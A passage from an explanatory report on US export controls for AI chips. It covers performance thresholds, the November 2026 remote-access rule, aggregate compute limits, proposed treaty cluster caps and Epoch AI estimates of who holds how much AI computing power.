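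The laboratory would also need to know how the designer limited the chip. A chip slowed by permanently disabled cores would run at the same speed in the laboratory as one slowed equally by software, but a buyer might be able to reverse the software limit.

The rule lets the laboratory test a sample from each batch. If every chip in the batch is faster than the exporter claims, testing one is enough to reveal the discrepancy. Sampling is much less likely to detect a few substituted chips. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 are more powerful than the rest, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including one of them.

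### The rule of November 2026

The most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, changes which exports need a licence but keeps the earlier tests for classifying chips. Its data-centre control applies to chips in the existing 3A090 classes. Morrison Foerster lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as additional destinations that require licences, with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only preapproved companies.

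The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an exception for shipments with low total processing performance. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so the agency may still revise the details.

### How fast the limits age

A fixed limit covers a growing share of products as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly chips improve by taking NVIDIA's top-performing data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and fitting a constant growth rate to each specification. The last column of the table gives the time for a tenfold increase, calculated from their doubling times.

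| Specification of the year's top chip | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit processing power | 68.7% | 1.32 years | 4.4 years |
| 64-bit processing power | 41.2% | 2.0 years | 6.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 2.66 years | 8.8 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 years | 8.9 years |
| Power consumption | 8.6% | 8.45 years | 28 years |

The A100, NVIDIA's best chip in 2020, was just over the TPP limit of 4,800. The B300 of 2025 has nearly twelve times that much TPP. If cheaper products improve at the same rate, a product with a tenth of the best chip's processing power reaches any given limit 4.4 years after the best chip does, which is how a rule written for data-centre chips comes to apply to CPUs.

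Density limits also become outdated. The H100's density of 19.4 is more than three times the limit of 5.92. At that density, an 83-square-millimetre chip, about a tenth the size of the H100's processor, would have a TPP of 1,600 and need a full licence if sold for data centres.

Processing power grows much faster than memory bandwidth, so a pair of fixed limits on the two also becomes unbalanced over time. The H200 is about equally far below both January 2026 limits. To fit the B300 under them, NVIDIA would have to cut its TPP by 63 per cent but its memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second by only 19 per cent. A future exportable chip under the same limits would therefore tend to have fast memory for its processing power, like the H20, and would be better suited to generating text than to training.

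### Earlier limits on computers

The US government had the same difficulty with whole computers in the 1990s. It rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, this was a theoretical peak weighted by bit length, but a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one, instead of half as in TPP.

In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary business computers soon reached it, and successive administrations raised it to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. This is close to the pace at which NVIDIA's best chips have improved since 2007.

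In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), found that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of computing capability. It also found that limits on single machines could not stop a buyer from linking many smaller, uncontrolled computers into a powerful one. Raising the limit would fix neither problem. In 2002 the office also found that the government had not adequately justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS.

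In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which is measured in weighted teraflops. To calculate it, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate for 64-bit floating-point operations by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (one that applies an instruction to many numbers at once) or by 0.3 if it is not, then adds up the results for the whole computer. A machine with 100 non-vector processors that each perform 0.01 trillion of these operations a second has an APP of 100 × 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3. The limit started at 0.75, and governments have raised it several times since.

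APP suited scientific simulation, which was the main concern about exports of powerful computers at the time. It doesn't count the 16-bit and smaller arithmetic that AI models mostly use. AMD's MI355X would have about 63 times the APP of NVIDIA's B300, although the two have similar 16-bit performance. Changing the APP limit could not have separated AI chips from other chips, so the agency needed a new measure in 2022.

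### Fixed or indexed limits

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that companies can plan around it. Developing a chip takes years, so a designer needs to know early whether it can be exported. An exporter can also compare a datasheet with a fixed number without knowing what anyone else sells. In comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in 2023, one company warned that small firms and even large foreign ones would "over-comply" with rules they could not understand and refuse legitimate sales. Another argued that simpler controls would also serve the agency's aims better, because companies would misunderstand them less often.

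An indexed limit would rise with the technology, for example by a set percentage each year or in line with the best chip on sale, and so keep ordinary products out of the controls without a new rule each time. If the government had raised the 2022 TPP limit of 4,800 by 62 per cent a year, the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues find across all NVIDIA data-centre chips, it would have reached about 23,000 by January 2026. The limit for case-by-case review that month was 21,000. The government had in effect raised one of its thresholds roughly as fast as the industry's chips improved, but in a single step that no exporter could have predicted.

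Another drawback of indexing the limit to the best chip is that NVIDIA could raise its own export limit by launching a faster product. The bit-length rule would make this easier. If the limit had been set at a quarter of the best chip's TPP, the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic alone would have raised it from 9,000 to 14,000.

The better approach depends mostly on the purpose of the control. A fixed limit makes sense if the danger is that a military can run a particular simulation or train a particular model, because the amount of computing needed does not grow when NVIDIA releases a new chip. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind the United States, a fixed limit widens the gap every year, while an index would hold it steady.

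Regular review is a third option. CSET wrote in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. The government has issued new rules on AI chips every year since, but the TPP level at which a data-centre chip needs a full licence is still 4,800.

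## Limits on totals: adding processing performance across chips

A limit on each chip's performance does not restrict how many chips a buyer can collect. Seven H20s, each just under the US limits of 2023, have slightly more peak processing power than one H100, which is far above those limits. Licences raise a similar problem, because an exporter reports the same chip specifications for 100 H200s as for 100,000. Governments therefore also limit totals. The usual measure is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all chips in a shipment, a data centre or a country.

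The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, states that developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most capable models. Over the previous decade, developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude. The agency concluded that it could influence where companies train such models by controlling those chips.

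### Aggregate TPP and unit counts

To calculate aggregate TPP, an exporter multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's TPP and adds the results. A shipment of 100 H100s and 50 B200s has an aggregate TPP of 100 × 15,832 + 50 × 36,000, or 3,383,200. Licence applicants must enter this total for each item they want to export, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a reprint of the US regulations as of August 2026.

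A count of chips is much less informative than aggregate TPP. A shipment of 150 chips, like the one above, would have an aggregate TPP of about 355,000 if they were all H20s and about 8.4 million if they were all B300s. Unit counts also depend on packaging. If NVIDIA sold each of the B200's two dies as a separate product, the number of units would double while the aggregate TPP stayed the same.

An inspector can count units just by walking through a warehouse. To check an aggregate TPP, the inspector also has to identify each chip's model and trust the manufacturer's published specifications.

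### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement had broad exceptions for close allies. Most countries that were neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo received a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That was enough for about 49,900 H100s or 14,100 B300s. If the government had set the quota at 50,000 chips of any type, a country could have imported 3.5 times as much processing power by choosing B300s over H100s.

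Smaller buyers had a separate allowance. Each recipient could import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This is equivalent to 1,699 H100s. These imports did not count towards the country's quota, so 30 recipients using their full allowances could have imported 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's quota for all three years.

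The government planned to monitor the allowance through paperwork. According to a summary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, recipients had to provide a certification and tell the agency when they reached the yearly maximum. Exporters had to give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equivalent to about 200 H100s.

Other limits in the rule were percentages. Under conditions reprinted by CustomsMobile, certain companies with advance approval could place no more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside the United States and its close allies. The total covered advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A company with 1 billion TPP could have placed up to 250 million in those other countries. Installing another 400 million at home would have raised the limit to 350 million.

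Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the government never enforced the rule. Parts of it remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In August 2026 the instructions for licence applicants still explained how to calculate totals for countries with a TPP quota. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the quotas and the yearly allowance.

### Half of US shipments

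The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule limits exports to China relative to US shipments rather than setting a fixed total. The rule's introduction sets the limit for shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the product shipped to customers for use in the United States, but the certification that applicants must provide applies the same percentage to aggregate TPP.

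For a single product, limiting buyers to half the aggregate TPP is the same as limiting them to half the number of chips, because every chip has the same TPP. Suppose US customers have received 400,000 H200s, each with a TPP of 15,832. Their aggregate TPP is about 6.33 billion. Half of that is about 3.17 billion, which is the aggregate TPP of 200,000 H200s.

A limit counted in TPP and a limit counted in chips would differ only if an exporter could combine products. Suppose NVIDIA had supplied US customers with 100,000 H200s and 400,000 B200s. Half of the combined TPP would be about 8 billion, enough to send roughly 505,000 H200s to China, while half of the combined units would allow only 250,000. The certification compares exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", so B200 sales do not raise the H200 limit of 50,000 in this example.

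A cap of half the US total allows China up to a third of the combined shipments to both countries. The US total includes shipments since the product first shipped commercially, but only of chips for use in the United States, so chips that an American cloud company installs in Malaysia don't count. The cap doesn't limit China's overall stock of chips, because each eligible product has its own cap and the caps rise as US sales grow.

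### Remote access above 12 million TPP

Quotas and caps on shipments do not stop a company from renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, therefore limits access to computing power. A company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent company is.

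The total includes only the capacity that these customers can use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s stays below the threshold if it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company (about 7.9 million TPP), while one with 1,000 H100s exceeds it if it rents out 800 (about 12.7 million). The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, including those that US companies operate. But by its terms it does not cover chips in the United States, as the National Law Review points out, because they have not been exported.

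The threshold still applies after delivery. If a data centre starts with other customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, the rule treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already provided this much access when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

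The agency also relies on an older control from 2023, which covers chips exported "for an entity" in an arms-embargoed country. According to Holland & Knight, the agency now interprets this to include cases where a company in such a country remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. A Chinese company that uses 120 of a data centre's 200 H100s has access to only 1.9 million TPP, but the older control applies because its share is 60 per cent. If it uses 1,000 out of 10,000, its share is 10 per cent, but the new control applies because 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP.

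Before this rule, the agency told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed 12 million TPP would draw about 1 megawatt. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier allowance applied to what one recipient imported in a year, while the new threshold applies to what restricted customers can use, whenever the chips arrived.

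DeepSeek trained V3, a model from late 2024, on 2,048 H800s in 54 days. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s would take about 146 days. A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 in that time and still stay under the threshold.

### The same total in four kinds of chip

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them have an aggregate TPP of 11,984,824, which is below the threshold of 12 million. One more brings the total to 12,000,656. The table shows the largest number of each type of chip that stays below the threshold, and the combined memory bandwidth of those chips. Each chip's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 SXM, 4.8 for the H200, 8 for the B200 and 4.0 for the H20.

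| Chip | Largest number below 12 million | Aggregate TPP | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 757 | 11,984,824 | 2,536 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 11,984,824 | 3,634 TB/s |
| B200 | 333 | 11,988,000 | 2,664 TB/s |
| H20 | 5,067 | 11,998,656 | 20,268 TB/s |

Adding up memory bandwidth is reasonable when each chip reads its own memory and works on its own requests. Added this way, 5,067 H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth of 757 H100s, although the two groups have almost exactly the same aggregate TPP. The H20s also have eight times the memory capacity, at 486 terabytes compared with 61.

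How much faster the H20s would generate text depends on how the operator uses them. If each chip runs its own 8-bit copy of Llama 2 70B with the largest batch that fits, the roofline limits calculated earlier are 590 tokens a second for one H100 and 1,540 for one H20. The whole fleets could generate about 0.45 million and 7.8 million tokens a second, a ratio of 17. If groups of eight chips share each copy, much more memory is left for attention caches, and the fleet limits rise to about 3.2 million and 10.7 million. The ratio falls to 3.3 because the H20s reach their arithmetic limit while the H100s are still limited by memory bandwidth. These figures leave out the time the chips need to exchange data.

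The two fleets have about the same theoretical speed for training or reading long prompts. The H20s would probably be slower in practice, because a developer would have to divide the job among almost seven times as many chips.

The H20 comparison is hypothetical because the November control covers only chips in the controlled classes, and the H20's TPP and density are just low enough to keep it out of them. H20s therefore add nothing to the total, so a foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company 5,067 of them, or 50,000, without reaching the threshold.

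For NVIDIA's newest chips, rounding can determine whether a data centre needs a licence. The National Law Review uses a TPP of 54,000 for the B300, based on 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while the figure used earlier was about 56,000. NVIDIA sells B300s in racks of 72, so three racks contain 216 chips, with an aggregate TPP of 11.7 million using the lower figure and 12.1 million using the higher one.

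### Open questions about the count

Law firms disagree on whether to count each restricted customer separately. WilmerHale describes the total as the combined access of all such companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a single company's access and recommends that data centres track computing power for each group of related customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Each has access to 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but their combined 12.7 million is above it.

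The count must also add up the chips in "linked data centers", which operate as a single pooled resource. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company together exceed the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a cluster between buildings. A digital connection is enough to link sites, and the law firms mention no minimum speed.

It is less clear which connections make data centres "linked". In Morrison Foerster's summary, linked sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Katten lists the same features but joins them with "or", so replication alone might be enough. Cloud companies often copy customers' data to a second site as a backup, so a large cloud company might then have to treat most of its sites as one data centre. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key issues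 in the public comments.

A Chinese company could also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. Its total would be 7,570 chips, but no data centre would exceed the threshold. If the company used its own software to make the ten clusters work together, the agency might consider them digitally linked. But the operators might not know about one another, so it is hard to see how any of them could calculate the total.

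TPP measures a rate, and the wording that the National Law Review quotes gives no period over which to measure access. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for one day a month has access to 31.7 million TPP on that day but only about 1.1 million averaged over the month. Under a literal reading, that one day is enough to require a licence.

The total is even harder to determine for shared services. According to Holland & Knight, the control also covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. If an AI company in Europe runs a chatbot on 10,000 H100s and 5 per cent of its traffic comes from Chinese firms, the relevant total could be 500 chips, which is below the threshold, or all 10,000.

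The rule exempts computing power used for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. The agency made this exemption because it believes these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be designed and used only for this purpose, and it may not generate new text, images or other content. The supplier must file a report that includes the customer and the aggregate TPP.

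Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 1,000 H100s for recommendations and 100 for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering computing power used exclusively for recommendations, so only the chatbot's 1.6 million TPP would count. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides computing power only for recommendations, so the company would lose the exemption and all 17.4 million TPP would count. Katten adds that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption, because it says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

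### Cluster limits in proposed treaties

Some proposed international agreements would set much lower limits. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries that joined would have to place every cluster whose chips have a combined TPP greater than that of 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough links between servers, or work together over a network.

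Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, so the limit is 47 times lower than the November rule's. It would allow seven B200s, four B300s or 106 H20s outside the declared facilities. Like the 12 million threshold, it is lenient for chips designed for fast memory.

The draft also prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which helps to explain the size of the cluster limit. The time a cluster needs is:

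Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the program achieves. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ dense 16-bit operations a second. They would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at that rate, or about five years at 40 per cent utilisation. At the same utilisation, 757 H100s would need about 39 days. A small undeclared cluster could therefore break the training limit only very slowly, although combining several such clusters could make this faster.

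President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included a reporting requirement for clusters based on both processing power and links. It applied to clusters in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. The order did not specify a bit length, an ambiguity that TPP avoids. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic.

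### What a chip registry would record

A treaty limit on clusters works only if inspectors can find the chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues discuss an international registry in which producers and sellers of AI chips report every transfer. Each chip would need a unique identifier so that inspectors could tell it apart from others of the same model.

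To support a limit on aggregate TPP, the registry would need to record at least each chip's identifier, model, TPP, owner and location. It would also need to record when a chip moves, breaks or leaves service. Otherwise the total could only grow, and an owner could hide a missing chip by claiming it had failed. If the registry also included memory bandwidth and links, its users could calculate other totals from the same records.

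The November 2026 rule creates something similar on a small scale. Its exception for US-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other newly controlled countries requires exporters to file monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product's name, classification and TPP, the quantity, and the date. The government can multiply TPP by quantity to estimate how much processing power arrived. But the listed fields do not include serial numbers, so an inspector who finds an H200 could not match it to a particular report.

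### Objections to aggregate limits

In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the quotas were too broad because they applied to a vast range of products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). A thousand H100s count the same towards a country's quota whether one company uses them to train a large model or 125 universities have one server each. The association also warned that quotas would push customers towards other countries' AI technology.

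The reply to the first complaint is that chips are easy to redirect. A government that exempts university servers has to make sure nobody later moves them into one large cluster or rents them out together. The AI Diffusion Rule compromised with a yearly allowance that let small buyers import chips without a licence. The November rule deals with the complaint more directly by counting only what restricted customers can use and exempting recommender systems. This makes it better targeted than a country quota but much harder to apply, because exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are, who owns them and what they do with the chips.

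Exporters may also be unable to get that information. A data centre in Malaysia might refuse to name its customers, or might not know that a customer is reselling capacity to a Chinese company. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This discourages exporters from deliberately staying ignorant, but it could stop legitimate sales to data centres that have promised their customers confidentiality.

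WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the legal authority to control remote access to chips. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, which has not become law, to extend its powers to remote access. But the agency presents the new control as a logical extension of existing ones, and the rule regulates the export and transfer of chips, which the agency clearly can control. Its authority is most doubtful where a data centre already owns the chips and only changes its customers.

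A fixed total also allows fewer chips over time, as each chip becomes more powerful. Reaching 12 million TPP took about 2,400 A100s, NVIDIA's best chip of 2020, but only about 215 B300s in 2025. If the best chip's TPP keeps growing by 69 per cent a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit processing power, about 27 chips will be enough by 2029. A fixed total is reasonable if the government wants to prevent a particular amount of computation, which takes the same aggregate TPP whatever the chip. It makes less sense if the government wants to limit only unusually large clusters, since a single rack could eventually exceed the threshold.

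The omission of memory and links is easier to fix in principle. A regulator could set a second limit, on total memory bandwidth, that the 5,067 H20s in the table would far exceed and the 757 H100s would not. Links would need a different approach because their speeds cannot be added across chips, but a rule could apply only to chips connected above a certain speed, as the 2023 executive order did. Each addition would give exporters another figure to calculate and designers another specification to adjust. A single total in TPP is much simpler, and it works best when the chips being added have a similar balance of processing power and memory.

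## Estimating how much computing power countries and companies hold

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips. Chip companies report revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold, and few customers disclose what they own. Epoch AI estimates the missing numbers in three linked databases, which cover chips sold, owned and used.

### From revenue to chips

For NVIDIA, Epoch AI starts with the "compute" revenue in the company's quarterly reports, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It subtracts 1 to 5 per cent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models according to what NVIDIA has told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price, drawn from press reports and analysts, to get the number of chips. For 2024, the prices are $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 and $10,000 to $15,000 for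 an H20.

Suppose NVIDIA earns $10 billion in a quarter, 98 per cent of it from hardware. If 80 per cent of the hardware revenue comes from H100s at $28,000 and 20 per cent from H20s at $12,000, NVIDIA has sold 280,000 H100s and about 163,000 H20s. If the true price of an H100 is $32,000, the number of H100s falls to 245,000.

Analysts have had one good opportunity to check such a model against NVIDIA's own figures. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted each of the two dies in a package as a chip, so analysts have to halve that figure before comparing it with the model's.

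Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's revenue that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025. Epoch AI calculates the price of a chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and applying Broadcom's profit margin. The newest model in the 2025 data, the TPU v7, costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it.

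Indirect estimates of how many chips a company has can be far off. Epoch AI first inferred from Amazon's large data centres that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its figure in March 2026. The first estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed total, while most of the database's 90 per cent intervals extend only a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure.

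### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chips using their peak rate of dense 8-bit operations:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit rate ÷ H100's 8-bit rate)

Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so each Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. For most chips, total processing performance (TPP) would give the same ratio. The B300 is an exception because its TPP is based on its 4-bit rate. A million B300s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits but 3.5 million by TPP.

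For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit rate instead. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but lacked 8-bit arithmetic would therefore count as half an H100, although both would have the same TPP.

The choice between processing power and memory bandwidth can matter much more. The table compares two hypothetical companies that own the same three types of chip in different numbers. The weights are each chip's 8-bit processing rate and memory bandwidth, divided by the H100's and rounded.

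| | Weight by processing power | Weight by memory bandwidth | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 6,000 chips | 2,000 chips |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
| Total by processing power | | | 10,750 | 7,300 |
| Total by memory bandwidth | | | 12,000 | 28,400 |

Company A has 47 per cent more processing power than Company B, but Company B has 2.4 times as much memory bandwidth. A developer about to train a large model would prefer Company A's chips, while a chatbot company with many users might well prefer Company B's.

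China's holdings raise the same problem, because NVIDIA sold so many H20s there. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that it shipped about a million in 2024. Those chips add 150,000 H100-equivalents to China's total when measured by processing power and 1.2 million when measured by memory bandwidth.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index shows that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit processing power grew 2.6-fold.

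### From chips to owners

NVIDIA does not disclose how much each customer buys, but it has repeatedly told investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among those companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending reports. For 2025, it attributes about 21 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google.

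Large customers also pay 5 to 10 per cent less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they make up half the market and get a 10 per cent discount, each dollar they spend buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 1.056, times as many chips as it would at the average price.

Power capacity gives a more direct estimate for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. That is about twice the H100's rating of 700 watts, because the rest of the server and the network also need power. For 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used the power needs of newer chips to convert this into about 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

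It then checked the result against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices and with 80 per cent of the chips rented out, the fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This is good evidence for the total but weaker evidence for the mix of chips, since a larger number of older chips could have earned the same amount.

The errors in estimates for different owners are related, so one owner can definitely have more computing power than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the world has between 15 and 25 million H100-equivalents, and one company owns 20 per cent of them and another owns 15 per cent. The first company has 3 to 5 million and the second has 2.25 to 3.75 million, but the first has a third more computing power whatever the world total is.

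### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. Epoch AI has since revised and extended its data, and now estimates that chips sold through the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100-equivalents, with more than 10 million of those sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

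In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that work, gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In a newer analysis from October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time is therefore now about nine months instead of seven. Some of the slowdown may be temporary, because NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

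Shipments of Google's chips grew faster than that average in 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but their total processing power doubled because the newer chips are faster.

The world total includes chips that have failed or been scrapped, because Epoch AI doesn't model retirement. This matters little while sales grow quickly. If sales grow 3.3-fold every year, chips more than three years old make up about 3 per cent (1 ÷ 3.3³) of all chips ever sold. At 2.5-fold growth, they make up about 6 per cent. If growth slows further, old chips will make up more of the total, and analysts will need to know how long chips last. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years.

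### Sold, installed, owned and used

A chip counts as sold when NVIDIA delivers it to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the final buyer switches it on. CoreWeave, for example, had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and about 852,000 including chips waiting for electricity. The world total excludes NVIDIA's unsold stock, which was then worth $21 billion, or about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales.

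Analysts can estimate how many chips are installed by looking for data centres. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and company announcements, then uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power capacity and chips. This survey can confirm that large numbers of chips are running, but by September 2026 it covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

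Electrical power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts. But Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has the most processing power, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and draws only 946 megawatts (Epoch AI). New Carlisle runs mainly on Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than NVIDIA's Blackwells.

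The computing power a company owns can differ from what it uses to develop and run AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but they also use them for search and advertising, and Google rents part of its fleet to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave the first estimates of how much computing power five AI developers used for research, training and inference.

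| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five figures add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total. Adding them to the owners' totals would count some chips twice, because chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon, for example, appear in both databases.

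Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches NVIDIA's sales over the period and divides the power among them. The main uncertainty is what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI gives only a 10 per cent chance that it includes cooling and other building systems, which would lower the estimate to just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

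A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, gives 1.64 million, very close to the power-based figure. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference. Two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so its total, including rented NVIDIA chips and TPUs, plausibly exceeds a million.

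### China's holdings

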